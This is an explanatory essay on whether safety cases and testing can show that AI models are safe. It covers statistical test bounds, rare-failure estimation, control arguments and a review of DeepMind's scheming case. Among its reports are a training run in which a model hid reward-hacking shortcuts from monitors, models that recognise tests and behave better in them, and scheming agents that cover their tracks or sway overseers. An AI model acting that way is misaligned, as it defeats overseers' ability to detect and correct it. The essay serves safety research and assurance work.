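If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. This formula gives the 3,000 past cases that the hospital needed for its triage tool.

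For a model with a billion interactions a day, the bound works out as follows.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in a thousand | 3 million a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 a day |
| 1.1 trillion | 2.7 in a trillion | 1 a year |

The bound does not predict how often a model will fail, and a model that passes a million tests may never fail. But a model that fails 1,000 times a day would also pass a million tests more than a third of the time, so passing does not show which kind of model was tested.

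The last row starts from a target of one failure a year. With 365 billion interactions a year, that is a rate of one in 365 billion, and supporting it takes three times that many tests without a failure. This is about 1.1 trillion tests, or three years of the service's entire traffic. The same ratio holds at any scale, so a claim of at most one expected failure in some period needs three such periods' worth of failure-free tests. Buhl and colleagues' example target of one in ten million a year would take about 30 quadrillion failure-free tests, even for a model with only a billion conversations a year.

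### Older results on ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

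Engineers might also try to extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, so it takes longer to find. A developer that patches a model whenever someone reports a failure faces the same difficulty.

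Fast testing helps when a system is lightly used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and 1.1 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. An AI system with a billion interactions a day receives about 11,600 a second. An AI developer can run far more copies at once than an aircraft maker can, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tests. Someone must also decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the test.

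Splitting the target between two safeguards seems to greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires both the model and a separate filter to fail. Three million tests of each without a failure would bound each failure rate at one in a million. If the two fail independently, they fail together at most once in a trillion interactions, so six million tests would replace 1.1 trillion.

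The saving depends entirely on the failures being independent. Butler and Finelli examined a similar idea, having separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions will not all fail at once. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Checking the assumption directly would mean testing for joint failures, which would again take a trillion tests.

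Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in the same year that testing could not establish reliability at these levels. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The two positions are compatible because testing can show that software meets a target of one failure in a thousand uses, but not one in a trillion.

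### How the assumptions fail for models

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent, they come from the same mix of situations as real use, the system stays the same, and someone notices every failure. All four conditions are doubtful for general-purpose models.

Tests are not independent when they resemble one another. If a developer writes 1,000 prompts and has software produce 1,000 variants of each, the million results may provide much less evidence than a million independent tests would. All the tests may also share a fault in the test environment, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did.

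The second assumption is harder to satisfy because the developer has no list of what users will ask next year to sample from. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a random thousand drawn from a list of voters. With a similar list of inputs, a developer could also learn from a sample, despite the huge number of possible inputs. Even the small model GPT-2 can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, and a real prompt is usually much longer. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for inputs that make the model fail instead of sending typical ones.

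Small differences between test prompts and real ones can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to evade safeguards. When they asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. One rewording, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", raised it to 19%. Testers who saw no harmful answers to the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the risk from the reworded request.

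Models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one later. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

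Some of that increase may be measurement error, because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find harm in 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. However, the same procedure found harm in only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so the judge cannot have made mistakes at that rate for every model. A developer that tests each prompt once will miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers.

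Tools and long tasks change what counts as one test. An agent that reads web pages and runs code takes many steps, and each result affects the next step. A million single questions answered without a failure therefore don't show that the agent would complete a million tasks without one. The web pages it reads may also change after testing. Angell and colleagues studied only single exchanges, with models that do not reason at length before answering.

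Strictly, the count of interactions has to start again whenever the developer changes the model. If a developer replaces its model every 60 days, each model will have had 60 billion interactions by the time it is replaced. Even a perfect record would still be consistent with about 18 failures a year. To apply the old evidence to the new model, the developer has to argue that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

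A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in use.

A clean record means only that the judge found no failures. If the judge catches a fraction s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so a judge that misses half the failures doubles the bound. The developer can make this correction if it has measured s on known failures. For a kind of harm that the judge never recognises, s is zero and the tests provide no bound.

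### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. They measure the probability p that each prompt produces harm, rather than only recording whether it did. They take the ten highest values and examine how the maximum grows with the number of prompts, n. The maximum rises in roughly a straight line with ln n when plotted as −ln(−ln p), and they extend that line to larger n.

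The main experiments used prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence for each. Forecasts based on 900 prompts estimated the risk among 90,000, and 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

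A tenfold error may be acceptable to a developer deciding which harms to work on first. A safety case needs greater accuracy, and it needs the extrapolation to hold over a much larger range. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a million tests to a year of use at a billion interactions a day means extrapolating over more than five and a half. They also assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, and did not study attackers who adapt.

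A second approach, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one gives it once in ten. The tester counts each such answer from the altered model as a thousandth of a failure, so the average over all samples estimates the original rate. In their experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, 10 to 20 times fewer than repeatedly sampling the original model would need. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside reviewers often don't have.

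Yang and colleagues estimate much lower probabilities by training the model's weights to make the rare event more likely. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in their most easily checked experiments, with training included. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs.

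These results are impressive, but the targets were easy. The models were small, the prompts were fixed, and most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probability from the model's predictions for each next token. Nobody can do this for an event like helping someone plan an attack. Checking an estimate of one in a billion to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs. These methods are needed because that much sampling is impractical, and for the same reason it is hard to find out whether they work on the harms that matter.

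The errors also tend to understate the risk. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the sample will probably contain none, and the estimate will be too low. The results may not reveal this, because the samples can agree well with one another while a whole route to failure is missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar weakness in methods that search for inputs that trigger a failure. For the rarest targets, these methods often find no such inputs and estimate the risk as zero. The paper proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which would suit a safety case.

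In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an altered one. They repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling, but their method still depends on a signal that detects the early stages of a failure.

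An estimate from any of these methods is weaker support for a safety case than a 3/n bound in one respect, because it can be too low even when its assumptions hold, whereas the bound is conservative whenever its own assumptions hold. A developer can reasonably treat a high estimate as a reason not to release a model, but a low estimate needs other evidence to support it.

### An indicator that improved while behaviour got worse

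Testers often measure a proxy for the property they care about, and training can then break the link between the two. Dragan and Popa (2026) give an example from Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Models sometimes score well in training by taking a shortcut the developer did not intend, such as writing a program that handles only the cases being checked instead of one that works. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the reasoning that the model writes out before answering.

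Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who tracked only how often the model openly discussed shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that it was becoming more honest in its work.

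If those features fairly measure the shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run that produced no released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other runs.

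The switch on the Southend train had the same flaw, since it sensed the piston rod and not the door. Unlike the door, a model can learn during training to satisfy whatever the developer measures, so an indicator that was accurate before training may be misleading afterwards. Google says the example is one reason it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A monitor that relied on the model's own mentions would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end, so a safety case's corrected bound after n clean tests would have risen from 3.4/n to 4.7/n. This change is modest, but Google could calculate it only because it had a second way to find shortcuts. A developer without one would have kept using the old figure, which further training might have made even less accurate.

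### Which claims tests can support alone

Tests are enough to support a safety claim when the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure, the tests come from the setting where the model will run, and someone can reliably recognise a failure. Tests can also refute a claim, since one harmful answer disproves the claim that the model never gives one.

| Claim | What tests can contribute | What else the case needs |
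|---|---|---|
| The triage tool misses fewer than one urgent patient in a thousand at this hospital | Enough evidence, after about 3,000 representative cases without a miss | New tests after a relevant change |
| The new model refuses harmful requests more often than the old one | Enough evidence for requests like those in the test | A reason to think that users' requests are similar |
| The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon | Evidence that it failed the tasks the testers set | An argument that the testers brought out its full ability |
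| Public use will cause at most one catastrophe a year | Evidence against rates above 3/n | An argument about how the model works, or about safeguards that fail independently |
| The model will behave as well in new conditions as it did in tests | Examples from the conditions sampled | An account of why its behaviour carries over |

The third claim is central to an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues report that when they sketch safety cases, one of the technical questions that keep arising is whether testers are eliciting capabilities correctly.

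A staged release can narrow the gap between testing and real use. If a developer routes 1% of a billion daily interactions to a new model for 30 days, it collects 300 million examples of real use. If it can reliably detect failures and finds none, it can be 95% confident that a full release would produce no more than ten a day on average, provided that the remaining users behave like the first ones. This works well for failures that the developer can tolerate once or twice. For a harm that must not happen even once, the developer needs a reason to expect good behaviour before the release begins, which has to come from some understanding of why the model behaves as it does.

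## Whether the science of AI can support assurance claims

Engineers usually get such a reason from a theory. An engineer who has measured how far a wing bends under known weights can calculate how far it will bend under an untested weight, because within a known range the bending is proportional to the load. She also knows from the theory which differences she can ignore, such as the colour of the paint. Sceptics argue that AI safety cases fail because there is no similar theory for AI.

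1. Tests cover some conditions, but a safety claim also covers conditions that nobody has tested.
2. To extend a result to untested conditions, a developer needs a theory of what affects the system's behaviour and what does not.
3. Engineers have such theories for reactors and airframes.
4. Nobody has one for large models.
5. So every safety case that extends a large model's test results to untested conditions contains an unsupported step.

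The fourth premise is hard to deny. A small rewording made Phi-4 far more likely to give a harmful answer, and the testers could not have predicted this from any theory.

In *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, Teixeira and colleagues compare making a safety case for advanced AI to estimating the risk of a nuclear reactor without understanding nuclear physics. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects designers to show that a new reactor's core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years, and it publishes a guide to calculating this, NUREG/CR-2300. An engineer lists the events that could start an accident and follows each one through the safeguards that might stop it. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, that sequence damages the core about once in 100,000 years. The engineer uses physics to work out which sequences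 end in damage, and the guide to check which assumptions and approximations are acceptable at each step. AI developers have no equivalent science or guide, and Teixeira and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently make a safety case for sufficiently advanced, high-risk AI.

### How much science the older industries had

The third premise overstates how mature the science was in the older industries. British nuclear operators had to write safety cases from 1965, 18 years before the American guide of 1983. Trains and aircraft later came to depend on software, but nobody had a theory that predicted how often it would fail, and judgement had to make up for much of what was missing. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) reports that expert judgement and checklists were among the methods safety professionals used most often to assess safety arguments.

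Still, the nuclear engineers of 1965 understood chain reactions and heat. They may not have known how often a valve would stick, but they could work out what would happen to the core if it did, so they knew which valves mattered and where to add a margin or a second valve of a different type. The developer of a large model often doesn't know which features of the model or its inputs matter, and so has a harder time knowing where to add a margin. The history suggests that an industry can start writing safety cases while its science is incomplete, but it doesn't suggest that an industry can do so with almost no science.

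### Safeguards around a model that nobody understands

The sceptical argument is weaker against a control argument, because the developer relies on safeguards and does not have to predict what the model will do. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through an example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team focused on scheming, where the agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions.

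Barrett and colleagues first tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. But the claim covered use inside Google, under oversight that customers do not get. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean harm above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Barrett and colleagues argue that Google DeepMind had mislabeled a control argument as an inability argument. They want developers to supply a safety case that customers can build on, as makers of car parts do.

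The team then drafted its own case, with the top-level claim that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the robots. The team divided the allowed risk among the possible causes of harm.

| Cause of harm | Share of the allowance |
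|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000, left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000, left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming, through the robots' code | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, through the company's own systems | Not yet set |

The first three shares already add up to 1 in 10,000, so the draft leaves nothing for an agent that diverts money or changes a supply contract. The team had marked the division as unfinished, but a reviewer can find this kind of error only if someone has written the numbers down.

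Two kinds of safeguard protect people from harmful code. The robots have physical limits that no code can override, and a monitor that works independently of the software. The code itself also has to pass several checks:

- Every change must match an approved requirement.
- Several automated tools examine it in an environment that the agent cannot alter.
- A further analysis covers the agent's whole history of changes, in case it has spread an attack over several of them.
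- Two people review any change that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of it.
- If the company confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and removes its work from every build until someone has checked it again.

Physical limits are the best answer to the sceptic. An engineer can use ordinary mechanics to show that a robot arm cannot exceed a certain force, whatever the agent has written. This works because the arm has to do the harm, whereas a chatbot that gives dangerous advice has no comparable part to limit.

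The code checks depend more on knowledge of the model. The team assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the entire review process, but cannot alter the tools that check its work. The team does not have to predict what this adversary wants, but it must know that the real agent is no more capable than the assumed one. The control argument therefore requires an upper limit on the agent's abilities, which again raises the difficulty of testing for them. It also requires an estimate of how many attacks the checks catch, for which the team had not yet gathered any evidence.

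An agent can also weaken the evidence, because it writes tests and descriptions of its changes, which reviewers might use to judge its code. The draft case therefore gives no weight to anything the agent has written unless someone verifies it independently.

The team recorded 18 defeaters. Eleven concern the argument taken from Google DeepMind, four concern the controls and three concern the structure of the case. Some of the most important are listed below.

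| Defeater | Severity and status, in the team's view |
|---|---|
| The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond | High, unresolved |
| The code checks may share a way of failing | High, open |
| Nobody has used the analysis of the agent's whole history before, so there is no past practice to set its target by | Moderate, unresolved |
| The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour | High for the inability argument, but irrelevant to the controls |
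| Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target | Moderate, open |
| Working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | High, and more evidence cannot settle it |

"Moderate" seems too mild a rating for the figure's missing derivation, since every share of the allowance follows from that figure. The team responded to the defeaters by changing RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence. RobotCorp can reasonably make the new decision without a mature science, because it can stop the work at any time.

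### What the person deciding has to understand

A good safety case used to be fair evidence that the people who wrote it understood their system. Barrett and colleagues think this evidence is becoming less reliable, because companies are more rushed and AI can now write a coherent argument that nobody has understood. They ask for two documents in addition to the safety case.

The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is enough for the decision. It must show that the argument holds up under challenge, is tied to fact by evidence, and either agrees with outside sources or differs from them for stated reasons. It must also justify its simplifications. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is untrue but true enough to be useful.

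That last requirement comes closest to the sceptic's complaint, because engineers with a mature theory know where a simplification is true enough. The team examined four simplifications in Google DeepMind's argument, including the assumption that stealth in an AI is equivalent to stealth in a person, and found that none was true enough. The team also checked outside sources, and British guidance on insider threats led it to notice that its own case ignored the agent's possible influence over employees.

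The person who will make the decision writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. In it, they claim an adequate understanding of the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They must be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of a change, challenge it and revise it. The proposed tests include finding errors planted by an expert, predicting each red-team result in writing before it arrives, and explaining the risks in one page to a production-line worker.

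The decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding but must give grounds for trusting it. They also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to fill the gap, justify relying on someone else, or not decide. In the trial, one entry recorded no understanding of where the 1 in 10,000 target came from, although the decision depended on it.

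Four people carried out the trial over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They designed the tests of understanding but did not run them, and no comparison group worked on the same problem without the method. The trial is therefore good evidence that the exercise exposes gaps, but it does not yet provide any evidence that the exercise leads to better decisions.

The team also applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. Their argument had to rely more on general theories and indirect evidence than on measurements of a particular system. An argument for the opposite conclusion would have the same problem.

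A safety case cannot supply a missing theory of why a model that behaves well in tests should continue to do so in use. RobotCorp's head of product development may rely on the safety engineers, who may rely on the model's developer, whose own researchers may not have such a theory. If the decision-maker discovers this, the safety case method leads to the right decision, which is not to deploy.

### How far interpretability can help

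Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, and a complete account of them might provide the missing theory. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding how models work, but now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that partial tools are needed more urgently. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor what a model writes may miss more. Nanda (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

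*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a promising tool for translating a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the pattern. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

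Such a finding is a defeater for any claim that relies on the test. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. To use a clean result in a safety case, a developer would need to know how often the tool misses such thoughts. Lindsey writes that evaluating, improving and deploying monitors that inspect a model's internal activity has become more urgent.

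Partial tools can also disprove an inability argument. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge through further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models trained this way. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who had relied only on the model's lower test scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

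Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Even if the hypothesis is right, a safety case still needs a way to use what each neuron does to estimate how often the whole model will fail.

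The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on theory, is trying to find a way to calculate the probability that a model will fail catastrophically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. Researchers would watch training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour. They would combine this estimate with a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure, then train the model to reduce it. The calculation would not require any observed failures, so it could in principle estimate failure rates far too low to measure by testing. But the plan is still a hope, and it needs a description of the inputs, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not have.

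### Research that would support particular claims

Teixeira and colleagues think that safety cases can be useful before anyone can write an adequate one, because they give separate communities something to work on together. Sociologists of science call such a thing a boundary object. In the Second World War, physicists treated the radio transmitter as an application of electrodynamics and engineers treated it as a design problem, yet they exchanged ideas while working on it. Similarly, a safety case could show basic researchers which knowledge is missing, help engineers design tests, and give policymakers standards to put into law.

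Experience in other industries gives some support for this. Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* found assurance cases useful for collaboration among experts from different fields, though the practitioners lacked tools and experienced staff. But the collaborators need to mean the same thing by their terms. RobotCorp's team could not tell what would satisfy or refute Google DeepMind's claim about "basic situational awareness", because nobody had defined the term precisely enough.

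Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute list open questions that could form the basis of a shared research programme. The table links the main questions to the claims that depend on their answers, and adds one about whether safety cases predict incidents. The studies in the table are suggestions.

| Open question | Claim it would support | Possible study |
|---|---|---|
| Do capability tests bring out a model's full ability, even if it deliberately underperforms? | The model cannot cause the harm | Hide known abilities in models and see whether testers recover them |
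| How far do test results generalise? | The model will behave in use as it did in tests | Publish predicted failure rates before release and compare them with actual ones |
| How can assessors quantify confidence? | The whole argument deserves the stated confidence | Score assessors on many claims that soon prove true or false |
| What form should the top-level claim take? | The system is "safe enough" | Give reviewers the same evidence with differently worded claims and compare their verdicts |
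| Do safety cases predict incidents? | Regulators and companies should rely on them | Record claims and defeaters before release, then match them to later incidents |

The study of hidden abilities could start now. If testers who did not know what to look for recovered the hidden ability in each of 60 models, they could be 95% confident that their tests miss fewer than about one in twenty such abilities. That figure would apply only to abilities hidden in similar ways, and a more capable model might find a better way to hide them. An inability argument that cited the figure would still be better than one that gave no error rate for its tests.

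An assessor's confidence is harder to check at the high levels a safety case needs. An assessor who gives 99% confidence to each of 300 claims should be wrong about only three of them, and so few errors allow only a rough check. An assessor who is reliable on everyday claims, such as whether a filter will block a known attack, also may not be reliable on claims about catastrophes.

AI researchers could follow the reactor example and base the top-level claim on an event that comes before the harm. Core damage comes before deaths among the public, and engineers can calculate its frequency from the design. A comparable event for a coding agent might be an action outside its permissions, which a company can observe and count. The developer would still have to explain how such actions lead to serious harm.

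Buhl and colleagues are optimistic that researchers can solve many of these problems by writing sketches and templates of safety cases. Sketches are a good way to discover what knowledge is missing, as in the RobotCorp exercise, but answering most of the questions in the table also requires experiments.

The study of incidents matters most for deciding whether to rely on safety cases at all. If most incidents involve hazards that no safety case mentioned, developers need better ways to search for hazards. If most contradict claims that assessors had rated as nearly certain, the evidence or the ratings are at fault. If most follow from defeaters that someone had recorded but left unresolved, companies released the models despite warnings in the safety cases.

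## Safety cases for one risk at a time

A developer may be able to say something reliable about one danger even without a general theory of how models behave. The most common response to generality is therefore to argue only that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of one named harm, such as a cyberattack, instead of claiming that the model is safe. This argument is called a risk-specific safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have begun to use safety cases in this partial way.

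### What a narrower claim buys

When a safety case covers one named harm, the developer can study a specific threat. In a simplified example from Ziosi and colleagues, a moderately resourced criminal group attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, using AI to harvest email addresses, generate the malicious software and write convincing messages. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues (2024) derive the proxy tasks for an inability argument from descriptions like this. If the model cannot write working ransomware even with good tools, that result directly supports the claim that the cyber risk is acceptable, which a general safety score would not do.

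A narrow claim also helps the reviewer. A ransomware investigator can judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks without also having to know virology. The case can be short enough for a small team to check every step.

The developer can weaken the claim further by stating a probability. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below some limit. The second claim is less reassuring, but the developer may be able to support it with more confidence.

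In exchange, the developer gives up the conclusion that the model is safe overall, which is the one most people want. An executive deciding whether to release a model has to consider every serious harm, and a good safety case for cyberattacks doesn't address biological weapons.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which RobotCorp's team tried to reuse, is a good test of the method because outsiders have since examined it in detail. The top-level claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two premises support this claim:

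1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

To support the first premise, Google DeepMind cited other researchers' work and drew an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the second, Google DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model mostly did poorly. In one stealth test, the model had to subvert a task and then cover its tracks. In most of the awareness tests, it had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file.

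*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this safety case by six people. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case independently and noted their doubts. They then checked each step for defeaters, modelled the system, worked out their own routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three arguments against the case. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the paper doesn't report any reply.

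### What the reviewers found

The headline claim in the diagram covers severe harm of any kind, but the argument and tests address only severe harm through scheming in internal use. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen this wording deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, but the safety case does not establish this. They recommend either stating the limits in the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm.

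The scope was also vague. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose the $1 billion threshold themselves, along with the alternatives of more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. A developer can therefore limit a safety case to one risk and still leave its claim too vague to test.

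A more serious flaw is in how the argument combines the two abilities. The logic is valid, because if harm requires both, showing that the model lacks one is enough. Moderate confidence about each ability can also give high confidence in the conclusion. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the confidence that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%.

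The reviewers doubt that harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A stealthy model does not have to work out its situation if someone describes it in the prompt. A model that understands its situation but cannot hide might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or cause harm openly with their agreement. If either ability is enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both. The same evidence, which gives 90% confidence that each ability is absent, then gives only 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9) that both are.

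The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind argue that its model lacks both abilities. That would improve the case but not fully repair it, because severe harm may require neither. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, without anyone having to hide anything. The reviewers also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release in 2012, although that loss is below their own threshold. These were accidents, so they do not show how easily a scheming model could cause harm on purpose, but they undermine the premise that ordinary oversight stops everyone except the most skilled saboteurs.

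Many of the tests also added little evidence. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, which is weak evidence against the claim. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use.

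The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it as research. They praised the case's explicit structure and the company's decision to release the tests. Google DeepMind had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters they list. The reviewers could point to the particular step that failed, which is good evidence that a narrow, explicit argument is open to useful criticism. However, listing defeaters does not resolve them, and the company had neither estimated the risks they left nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

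### Adding the cases together

A developer that wants to cover more than scheming needs more cases. Lee and colleagues observe that existing AI examples tend to be isolated, with no overall synthesis. Suppose a developer writes five, on cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and scheming, and a reviewer has 95% confidence in each. The two rules that Barrett and colleagues applied to the shutdown argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out, also work for whole cases. Multiplying the confidences gives:

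0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Adding up the doubts, as if they never overlapped, gives:

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

The reviewer can therefore be 77% confident that all five cases hold if they are independent, and 75% confident in the worst case. To be 95% confident in all five, the reviewer would need about 99% confidence in each. These figures don't account for risks that nobody listed. If the reviewer is 90% confident that there is no sixth serious risk, the 77% and 75% fall to about 70% and 65%.

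These figures do not mean that the chance of a catastrophe is 23% or 25%, because a safety case can fail through an unsound argument even if the model never does any harm. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to a weather forecaster's track record. A forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20 deserves 95% confidence, but that figure does not measure how bad the weather is on the twentieth day.

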